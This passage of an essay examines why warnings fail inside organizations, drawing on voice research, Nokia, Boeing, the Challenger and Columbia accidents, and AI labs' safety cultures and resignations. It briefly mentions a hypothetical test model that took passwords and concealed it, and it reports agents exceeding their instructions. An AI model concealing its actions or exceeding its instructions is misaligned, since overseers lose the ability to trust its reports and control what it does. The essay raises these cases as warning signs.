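Detert and Edmondson thought that people learn these beliefs early in life, from parents, teachers and coaches. Knoll, Neves and colleagues suspected that people also pick them up at work. For *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, they surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organizations in Portugal. The questionnaire distinguished silence out of fear ("because of a fear of negative consequences") from silence out of resignation ("because nothing will change,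 anyway").

Members of the same team tended to hold similar implicit voice theories, and about 23% of the variation in these beliefs lay between teams. Teams that saw their manager as open to criticism held the beliefs less strongly. But a model that included managers' openness accounted for only about 4% of the variation, so most of it must have had other sources, perhaps childhood, earlier jobs or the imprecision of the questionnaire.

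Fear and resignation often occurred together, but they were related differently to managers' openness and employees' implicit voice theories. On seven-point scales, teams that rated their manager one point more open scored 0.75 points lower on resignation and 0.49 points lower on fear. Employees who scored one point higher on implicit voice theories scored 0.42 points higher on resignation and 0.59 points higher on fear. One reading is that an approachable manager can persuade people that speaking up is worthwhile, but has more trouble removing fears they brought to the job.

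That reading goes a little beyond the evidence. Knoll and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they could not tell whether open managers weaken the beliefs or whether employees who hold the beliefs strongly see their managers as less open. Also, among members of the same team, only three of the five beliefs clearly reflected a single underlying attitude.

### Psychological safety and the errors people report

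Psychological safety is about one particular team, while implicit voice theories are beliefs about bosses and workplaces in general. The best-known research on psychological safety began with a result that looked wrong.

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected better-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. The units ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 detected errors per thousand patient days. Edmondson separately surveyed nurses, doctors and pharmacists about how their units worked. Units whose members thought more highly of their nurse manager had *more* detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

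Edmondson's explanation was that the investigators could count only the errors they found out about. Suppose the staff of one unit make 20 errors and reveal 80% of them, while the staff of another make 30 and reveal 20%. The investigators would count 16 errors in the first unit and 6 in the second, so the more dangerous unit would look much safer.

Two other findings supported this. Edmondson found that the number of errors known from voluntary reports correlated 0.79 with how well the nurse manager coached her staff. The correlation was only 0.31 for errors that also turned up in the charts, because detecting those depended less on anyone's willingness to talk. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed the eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. In the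 most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager had made her feel "on trial".

With only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance, and 45% of the people Edmondson surveyed did not reply. She also said that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors they revealed, so open units may or may not have been safer. But her study gives a good reason to distrust a low number of reports, including incident reports at an AI lab.

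*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) gave psychological safety the definition most researchers now use. Edmondson distinguished it from cohesion because members of a close-knit group may be unwilling to disagree. Her questionnaire asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team." Another statement said that the team often held mistakes against people, and agreeing with that statement lowered the score.

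For this study she surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She also asked managers outside each team, who received its work, to rate it. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what she called learning behavior, such as asking for help, seeking feedback, talking about errors and trying new things. They also performed better, apparently because of the learning. Psychological safety varied a good deal from team to team, so an employee's willingness to admit an error may depend more on her team than on her company.

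*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of 117 studies covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. Earlier research had linked psychological safety to speaking up, sharing information and good relationships with leaders in many kinds of workplace. Most of that research was done in countries where people are fairly comfortable with uncertainty, so we know less about how the idea applies where people expect one another to follow established ways.

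### The trouble with asking people

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. In Edmondson's study of the furniture company, the correlation between psychological safety and learning behavior was 0.80 when team members rated both, but 0.60 when outside managers rated the learning behavior instead. Someone who is happy with her team may answer every question about it favorably, which makes separate things look more closely related than they are. But the managers saw less of what went on inside the teams, so the true figure could lie between the two.

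A meta-analysis cannot remove a weakness that most of its studies share. Frazier and colleagues could compare studies in which one person supplied all the answers with studies in which a supervisor supplied some of them. But a supervisor cannot rate what an employee keeps to herself. According to a summary of *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, which searched the literature in October 2021, all 217 studies it reviewed relied on self-report and none observed behavior.

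Self-reports may exaggerate how strongly silence is related to its causes and understate how much silence there is. People forget the times they kept quiet, or prefer to think of themselves as people who speak up. They may not notice when an implicit voice theory keeps them quiet, even if they would agree with it on a questionnaire. The most frightened people may never see the questionnaire. Knoll and colleagues recruited organizations by first approaching someone in management, so a manager who didn't want to know what staff thought could decline.

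Voice and silence are not simply opposites, although many studies measure how often people speak up and assume that whoever speaks less is hiding more. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) argued in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* that each has its own relationships with other aspects of work. An engineer who reports nine bugs but hides her doubts about the product would score high on voice while withholding her most important concern. Similarly, several of the MBA students could talk to their bosses about a particular task or project, but not about broader problems with the organization.

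Trials that try to raise psychological safety can show cause and effect better than surveys can. For AI labs, there is little evidence even from surveys. The Institute for Classical Dialogue, an independent organization, has invited junior staff at AI safety organizations to take a four-minute survey about silence. The institute claims in its invitation that rank is the strongest predictor of whether employees speak up, but it cites no study. People who answer a public invitation may also be less afraid than those who don't.

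### Ten witnesses to the same hazard

If silence is partly collective, having many people who could notice a problem gives less protection than it seems. Suppose ten employees see the same hazard and each has a 20% chance of speaking up. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay quiet is 0.8^10, or about 11%, which leaves an 89% chance that at least one speaks. That chance is lower if each employee's silence makes the others more likely to stay quiet.

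Now suppose the ten employees share a climate. Each speaks up with probability 0.02 in a quiet climate and 0.38 in an open one. If the two climates are equally likely, the average is still 0.20, so a company that surveyed all its staff would notice no difference. But the chance that at least one of them speaks up is 18% in the quiet climate (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 99% in the open one (1 − 0.62¹⁰), which averages to about 59%.

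| | Chance that at least one of 10 speaks | Chance that at least one of 20 speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.20 each | 89% | 99% |
| Quiet climate, 0.02 each | 18% | 33% |
| Open climate, 0.38 each | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Quiet or open, with equal odds | 59% | 67% |

The open climate cannot make up for the quiet one. With independent witnesses, the chance that somebody speaks is already 89%, so the open climate raises it only to 99%, while the quiet climate cuts it to 18%.

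Ten witnesses who share a climate in this way give about as much protection as four independent ones. Doubling their number to 20 raises the chance of a warning from 59% to 67%. Adding one outsider to the original ten would also raise it to 67%, if she too sees the hazard and has a 20% chance of speaking up regardless of the climate.

The example's numbers are invented, but the amount of clustering is plausible. In the example, the difference between climates accounts for about 20% of the variation in who speaks. In the Portuguese survey, differences between teams or organizations accounted for 16% to 25% of the variation in silence. The comparison is loose because the survey recorded people's reasons for past silence on a seven-point scale, while the example is about whether someone speaks on one occasion.

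A shared climate also changes what an executive should conclude when nobody objects. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious flaw, that ten people would have noticed any such flaw, and that nobody would raise a false alarm. If the ten decide independently whether to speak up, their silence should lower her estimate to about 1%. If they share a climate but she doesn't know whether it is quiet or open, her estimate should fall only to about 4%. If she knows the climate is quiet, her estimate should fall only to about 8%.

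## How warnings weaken on their way to decision-makers

When an employee does speak up, the decision-maker seldom hears the original warning. Managers shorten it as they pass it along, other departments may hold evidence that would strengthen it, and the problem may already have a reassuring label. A warning can lose most of its force this way even if nobody tries to hide it.

### Softening bad news

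Suppose a warning passes through four layers of management, and each manager passes on 70% of its force. The decision-maker receives about 24% (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24), even though every manager passed on most of what they heard. Removing a layer would raise the figure to only 34%. For half of the warning's force to get through all four layers, each manager would have to pass on 84%.

These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody can measure the force of a warning. An executive can't correct for softening by assuming that everything is four times as bad as it sounds, because some managers soften more than others and softening often removes a particular fact. Lena's manager, for example, left out that her model had concealed what it did, and the executive can't work out that detail however worried she is.

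Managers have to shorten reports because nobody at the top could read them all, but a frightened manager is likely to cut the worst news. Timo Vuori and Quy Huy described this in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), a study of how Nokia lost its lead in mobile phones between 2005 and 2010. They interviewed 76 people, mainly Nokia's top managers, middle managers and engineers.

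Nokia's top managers feared competitors and investors, while its middle managers feared their own bosses and colleagues. Some middle managers described executives who shouted at people. Top managers pushed for faster results without explaining how serious the outside threat was. Middle managers didn't want to look incapable, so they kept quiet about problems with the company's software or gave optimistic reports. The optimism led top managers to think Nokia could deliver more than it could, so they pushed harder.

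The interviewees knew by then that Nokia had lost to Apple and Google, and fear may be a more comfortable explanation than poor judgment. Nokia might have lost even if everyone had been candid. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how people at Nokia reported bad news than of how much that harmed the company.

Official reviews of Boeing found similar pressure. Some Boeing employees check the company's designs on behalf of its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In its 2020 report, the committee described an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. In 2024, an expert panel that the FAA convened still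 found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Some of the employees it interviewed doubted that they could report a problem without retaliation.

### Splitting the evidence

A warning can also fail because nobody has enough of the evidence. Suppose three teams at an AI lab each notice something odd about a new model. Each team initially sees a 2% chance of a serious flaw, and each observation triples the odds. Each team should then put the chance at about 6% based on its own observation, which may not seem worth delaying a launch for. If the observations are independent, someone who knew about all three should put the chance at about 36%.

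In 2012, a Boeing test pilot practiced in a simulator for the mistaken activation of MCAS, software that could push the 737 MAX's nose down. He took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The House committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA, so regulators approved the plane without knowing something the company had known for years. MCAS later played a part in both 737 MAX crashes.

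In *System Effects*, Vaughan uses the term *structural secrecy* for the way an organization's structure can make a problem look less serious to the people responsible for oversight. Her example is NASA's space shuttle program. Senior officials reviewed every launch but relied on the project teams for the engineering analysis. NASA's internal safety office got its money and authority from the organization it was supposed to check, and couldn't run its own tests to challenge the project teams. An outside safety panel was more independent, but it visited only occasionally and usually heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers already considered it serious.

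A launch could pass many reviews that all relied on the same analysis. Adding reviewers gives little protection if they all repeat one team's mistake.

### How O-ring damage became acceptable

Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. The boosters were made of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments.

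The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to 1977, when a test showed that pressure made the joint open slightly instead of closing. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Morton Thiokol, which built them, did not think the test showed a serious problem, and the joint stayed as it was. Neither organization expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, but when it did, they raised the amount of damage they would accept.

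| Flight | What engineers found | How NASA and Thiokol treated it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded 0.053 inches of a primary ring | Top officials did not hear of it at the review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Two primary rings had eroded | Acceptable, because a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in the laboratory and Thiokol calculated a maximum loss of 0.090 |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, soot had blown past primary rings | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
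| April 1985 | A primary ring in another type of joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had eroded too | Marshall imposed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The decision after the February 1984 flight set an official limit of 0.090 inches on O-ring erosion. Thiokol's calculation left a margin of only about 5%, but from then on, erosion below the limit looked like evidence that the engineers understood the joint. Then a ring eroded by almost twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that this should have cast doubt on the whole analysis. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, replied that engineers had blamed the erosion on a leak test run at too low a pressure, which could miss a ring that wasn't sealing.

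The remedy was to test at a higher pressure, but that blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, giving hot gas a path to them. In the first nine flights, engineers had found only one damaged ring of the type that later failed. After NASA raised the test pressure for those joints to 200 pounds per square inch, engineers found damage on more than half the flights. Mulloy and Thiokol's engineers knew about the connection, but they wanted to be sure that each joint passed its test.

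Warnings were also softened as they moved up. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol prepared a detailed analysis that mentioned low temperature as a likely cause of the soot. Marshall's managers discussed an 18-page version, but the version that reached the top-level review was a single page that did not mention temperature.

Vaughan explains why people who were trying to be careful accepted damage to the shuttle's O-rings. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and every mission had anomalies. A flight with a damaged ring was often followed by one with little or no damage, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. The record cold of January 1985 looked like a freak event. Once erosion had become common, engineers took it as a sign that the rings were behaving as predicted. NASA did stop flying for problems that looked clearly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct, but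 it wouldn't spend the time and money to fully investigate damage that the shuttle seemed to withstand.

Vaughan says these choices were made in a "culture of production," in which keeping to the schedule was part of doing a good job. The House Committee on Science and Technology went further, concluding after its own investigation that the push for 24 flights a year had directly contributed to unsafe launches.

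Some people at Thiokol did not accept the damage. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer there, warned his vice president in writing that a failed joint could cost lives. Thiokol set up a team to fix the seals, but by October its members were complaining of constant delays. One of them, Robert Ebeling, began a report with "HELP!" He came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had a fix. When the commission asked if he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

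### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at launch the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F. In a telephone conference with Marshall that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at least that warm. Boisjoly explained that cold rubber hardens, so sealing the joint would be like pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

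Someone pointed out that soot had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the soot on the cold flight had been much worse, but he couldn't quantify the danger. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but that he would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and asked whether it wanted him to wait until April.

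Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately but took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. When a NASA manager asked for further comments, nobody spoke.

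Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund told the Presidential Commission that the roles had switched that evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He realized this only days later. The change mattered because no shuttle had flown below 53°F, and the evidence was too thin to prove either safety or danger. With the burden of proof reversed, that uncertainty became a reason to launch rather than wait.

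The engineers could have made a stronger case from data that NASA already had. The managers looked only at flights with damaged rings, which had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. The commission compared these with the undamaged flights, which nobody had done before the launch. Rings were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest is about 1 in 300.

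The objection also did not reach the people in charge. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, had advised telling Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, but Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to. Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the matter a booster problem that managers at his level had resolved. Aldrich testified that he had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and two other senior officials.

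The commission blamed Marshall's habit of trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to please a major customer. Vaughan thinks the problem was that people at NASA had come to define the erosion of the rings as safe. In her view, everyone there knew about the erosion, and people were not hiding bad news.

Vaughan's explanation fits the years before the launch better than the night before it. NASA headquarters had received a detailed history of the damage in August 1985, along with advice that it was safe to continue flying, so more information of that kind might have changed nothing. But Aldrich and his superior did not know about the formal launch restriction or its six waivers, and never heard that Thiokol's engineers wanted to wait. Some officials later said that they would have stopped the launch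 if they had known. They may have been too sure of this, since they said it after seven people had died, but Reinartz and Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by telephone and could have given him the chance to stop the launch.

### What recurred at *Columbia*

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth, killing another crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

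The design rules did not allow for foam strikes, but the shuttle kept surviving them. NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance issue and called anomalies within its past experience "in-family." Two flights before *Columbia*'s last, a large piece of foam struck a booster. Managers classified the strike lower than earlier ones of its kind and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after *Columbia* had flown.

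The burden of proof again shifted to the engineers, who wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. Shuttle managers canceled a first request, apologized for the engineers' failure to use the proper channels, and asked the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the images. The engineers could hardly show that the damage was dangerous without those images.

The team studying the strike described its analysis as incomplete and uncertain. The manager who received it thought it was rigorous and summarized it aloud for the mission's leaders without mentioning the uncertainties. When the leader of that meeting asked if anyone had anything to add, the engineers kept quiet, as Thiokol's engineers had in 1986.

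The *Challenger* decision involved 34 people on one telephone call, whereas news of the foam strike on *Columbia* spread quickly across NASA, and engineers at several centers began studying it without waiting for orders. Worried engineers had written repeated memos before *Challenger*. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no similar series of memos about the foam, so NASA may have normalized that problem even more completely.

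NASA had reorganized after *Challenger*, and many employees believed the reforms had made it a different agency. But budget cuts later reduced its safety staff, and the new safety office never received the direct authority the commission had recommended. This time the board called for an engineering authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs.

The parallel between the accidents is weaker support for Vaughan's theory than it first appears. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that draws the parallel. The chapter cites documented events, but another writer might have put more weight on the differences. Both accidents also happened at the same agency, so they provide little evidence about how often similar habits lead to disaster elsewhere.

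### Judging warnings after the fact

Most ignored warnings are not followed by a disaster, so nobody investigates them. Suppose engineers object to 100 launches, each with a 4% chance of failing, and managers overrule them every time. About 96 launches will succeed, and the managers may decide that engineers worry too much. About four will fail, and each time investigators will find that managers ignored a warning. Both groups need to know whether a 4% risk was worth taking to avoid a delay, but neither learns this.

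A run of successes is also weaker evidence of safety than it feels. The shuttle had flown 24 successful missions before *Challenger*'s last flight. If each flight had carried a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, there would still have been about an 8% chance of 24 successes in a row. The shuttle then flew 87 safe missions between the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents. Even with a 1 in 50 risk on each flight, a run that long would have had about a 17% chance of happening.

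The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe flight with a damaged ring persuaded managers to lower their standards a little more. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the comparison was possible only in hindsight. Someone playing Russian roulette knows he might die on the next turn, whereas NASA's managers thought they had shown that the next flight was safe. Most of them probably did believe this, as the board said, but Feynman's logic holds because surviving a risk does not reduce it.

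One way to guard against hindsight is to ask which criticisms would still hold if *Challenger* had landed safely. Mulloy's complaint about timing was reasonable, because a permanent 53°F limit could have disrupted the program for months. If the launch had gone well, hardly anyone would remember Boisjoly's objection. But it would still have been a mistake to make engineers prove that the boosters would fail, to leave the undamaged flights out of the comparison, and to keep the argument from Aldrich. On an earlier call that day, Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon, which would have caused little disruption.

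### Why AI warnings are harder to judge

The comparison with AI labs has limits. Everyone at NASA and Thiokol agreed that a failed O-ring could destroy a shuttle by letting gas burn through the joint. They could measure O-ring damage in thousandths of an inch and compare it with a limit. Researchers at an AI lab may disagree about whether a model's behavior is dangerous, and they often have no limit to compare it with.

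Lena's manager, for instance, might decide that her three password cases happened only because the test was artificial. He could be normalizing a warning sign, or he could be right. If the lab releases the model and nothing goes wrong, that won't prove him right, just as the shuttle's safe flights didn't prove that it was safe.

Lena can easily repeat her test thousands of times, an advantage Boisjoly didn't have because Thiokol couldn't launch thousands of shuttles in the cold. With enough tests, she can measure how often the model takes passwords and hides it. But she won't know how the model will behave outside the test, or how much harm would follow.

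The shuttle's measurements were also less reassuring than they looked, because Thiokol's maximum was wrong and neither Thiokol nor NASA fully understood how the joint sealed. Still, a ring that lost 0.171 inches had plainly exceeded a limit of 0.090, and NASA had to explain that away. An AI lab without a limit can go from calling concealment alarming to calling it typical of new models without having to explain the change, and nobody can point to when it lowered its standards.

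A lab can make the difference easier to see by deciding in advance what would change its plans. Suppose Lena's team had agreed before testing that any concealed use of a password would delay the launch until someone had explained it. If managers then called three cases acceptable because the launch was a week away, they would be moving the limit, much as NASA did. If they instead postponed the launch, investigated, and told Lena why they thought the behavior was harmless, she might still disagree, but she would have little reason to say they had ignored her.

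## Mission, competition and doubt inside AI labs

Lena's lab is invented, but people at real labs have described what happens to their doubts, some after resigning and some while still employed. Many of them talk about danger more publicly than Thiokol's engineers did before the *Challenger* launch. Some say that their own industry could kill everyone, yet keep working in it. Something at the labs may be keeping these doubts from influencing decisions, or the staff may have thought it through and concluded that they do more good by staying.

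### A resignation and two replies

On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote.

Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff had not questioned enough, writing that they "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." He thought Anthropic's staff had questioned their work and understood the risks well, but carried on because they were "locked in a race to get there first," believing that no rival would behave as responsibly.

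In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He expected it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic equity suggests he was sincere, but four months is not long to learn how a company makes decisions.

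Two Anthropic research leaders backed parts of his account without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as intended), wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one.

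Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and said he was writing in a personal capacity, thinks AI developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. He added that more senior employees are generally more worried. At Nokia and NASA, by contrast, senior people had often heard less about the danger than their subordinates. If Marks is right, Anthropic's leaders already believe AI is dangerous, but they could still fail to hear about a fault in a particular model.

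Anthropic had issued no corporate response to Coxon when The Next Web published *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The replies are good evidence that senior researchers there can say alarming things in public, but weaker evidence of what would happen to a new employee who called next week's launch reckless.

### If we stop, somebody worse will build it

Marks's two reasons lead to two versions of the race argument. One is about what a lab would lose by slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. The table gives invented scores for how well a lab does in each situation.

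| | Rival slows down | Rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| This lab slows down | 3 | 0 |
| This lab keeps racing | 4 | 1 |

This lab scores one point more by racing than by slowing down, whatever the rival does. If both labs reason this way, each scores 1, although each could have scored 3 if both had slowed down. Everyone at both companies could understand this and still see no way for their own company to stop.

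Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, disputes the scores. He argues that a company does not automatically lose by choosing safety and longer development cycles, according to AInauten's *I worked at OpenAI. Here's how tech companies can prepare*. If a cautious lab could score 2 instead of 0 against a racing rival, slowing down would be its better response.

The other version is about what the world would lose. It assumes that somebody will build the technology, that the lab is more careful than whoever would replace it, and that the good the lab does by taking part outweighs the harm of speeding up development. Coxon attributed this reasoning to Anthropic's staff.

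Under this argument, alarming evidence can strengthen an employee's reason for staying. Suppose she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if her lab stays in the race and 12% if it drops out. She then sees alarming test results and doubles both figures, to 20% and 24%. Her reason for staying is now stronger, because her lab's participation seems to reduce the risk by four percentage points instead of two. To persuade her to stop, evidence would have to change her estimate of the difference between the two figures, not just show that AI in general is more dangerous.

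The race argument can limit questioning without silencing anyone. Staff can talk freely about the danger of AI, and their work will still seem justified. To challenge the work, they would have to ask whether their lab really is more careful than its rivals, whether those rivals are as reckless as people say, and how much their lab's progress makes everyone else hurry.

Those questions are harder to answer and less pleasant to raise. Employees see little of what happens inside other labs, and only one lab can be the most careful. Coxon did question the comparison, telling Axios that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. A lab's safety advantage can also shrink as it competes. According to The Next Web, Anthropic abandoned a commitment in its safety framework in February 2026 that had applied regardless of what rivals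 did.

The argument could still be correct. No lab can stop the others by pausing its own work, and the US government has shown little interest in stopping them all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). But an argument that can justify going ahead at almost any level of danger needs regular checking, and the people best placed to check it work for companies that benefit from it.

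### Belief in the mission

The race argument is most persuasive to people who trust their own lab, and the labs' missions encourage that trust. OpenAI says its mission is to work out how to make sure that increasingly powerful AI benefits everyone. Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety.

Employees can hold their company to its mission. When Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team in February 2026, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not say exactly why he was leaving. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI, citing deep reservations about its advertising strategy and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate people.

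A mission can also make doubt feel less urgent. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, Brundage was worried at first, but he was partly reassured by how many of his colleagues had already raised the same concern. People at CCC, the IT consultancy, dismissed their doubts because nobody else seemed to have any, whereas an employee at a lab full of worried people may relax because they assume that such a thoughtful group will get the decision right.

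Executives at both companies have also argued that safety and capability need not conflict. They say more powerful models follow their users' intentions better most of the time, and they hope such models will help make later ones safe. Nolan notes that the consequences can be worse when a powerful model goes wrong. The executives may well be partly right, since researchers need capable models to study. But their view also makes building a stronger model a kind of safety work, so an employee who asks whether to build it may be told that safety depends on it.

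### Launch pressure and trial and error

When Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, he said that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). More than two years later, a colleague who had stayed at OpenAI made a similar complaint.

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches. On October 3, 2026, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that he had quit after three and a half years because the company's "culture is broken." He said OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, releasing systems and improving the safeguards when problems appeared. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable (quoted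 in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

OpenAI calls the approach iterative deployment and has a serious argument for it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the company as saying it no longer expects advanced AI to arrive in one sudden jump. OpenAI argues that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In reply to Robinson's essay, the company said it continues to improve its safety measures.

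OpenAI and Robinson can both be right about different risks. Trial and error works well when mistakes are small and someone can correct them. OpenAI's argument depends on each system being only a little more dangerous than the last, so that the company can learn from a failure without the harm being too great. Robinson thought the potential harm was growing too fast. He wanted labs to run more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake would not cause a disaster.

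The fullest account of the essay comes from 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), a Chinese financial news site. Robinson wrote that he and his colleagues were rushing so much that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes. He also could not recall meeting a colleague with practical experience keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns.

Neither problem is functional stupidity in the strict sense, because more time would help people who are too rushed to think, and a company can hire people who know about reactors. His complaint that people in Silicon Valley are confident they can always fix whatever goes wrong is closer to what Alvesson and Spicer meant. Someone who believes that has little reason to ask for more time or for experts from other industries.

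OpenAI does not always put the launch first. KOA's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), which also covers Robinson's essay, reports that the company delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not meet the company's safety standards. However, the delay followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions, so it may also be an example of the pattern Robinson described, in which the company becomes stricter after something has gone wrong.

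### Control over what researchers publish

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

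Labs have legitimate reasons to hold some work back. A paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards could help criminals, and a paper on training methods could help competitors. OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 model at first because it feared malicious uses. But a paper can be both embarrassing and dangerous, and outsiders who never see it cannot tell which concern led the lab to withhold it.

Such control could also discourage research before it starts. A researcher who expects the company to block a paper on a model's failures may choose another topic. There would then be no rejected paper to complain about, and the failures might go undiscovered. This is a plausible effect of what Kokotajlo described, but one former employee's account is not enough to establish how often it happens.

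Labs do let their staff publish some alarming writing. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post arguing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in a personal essay that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act," according to Axios. But both were writing about the whole industry. The communications department might respond differently to a paper that gives the failure rate of a product currently on sale.

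### Closing and merging safety teams

OpenAI has repeatedly broken up teams whose job was to think about the dangers of its work, each time with an organizational reason.

In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, a team set up to work out how to control AI smarter than people, just after its two leaders, Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a member of the team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the company was splitting it up and merging it into other teams. OpenAI said it wanted to integrate the work more deeply across its research. That October it also dissolved a team that Brundage had led, which studied whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI.

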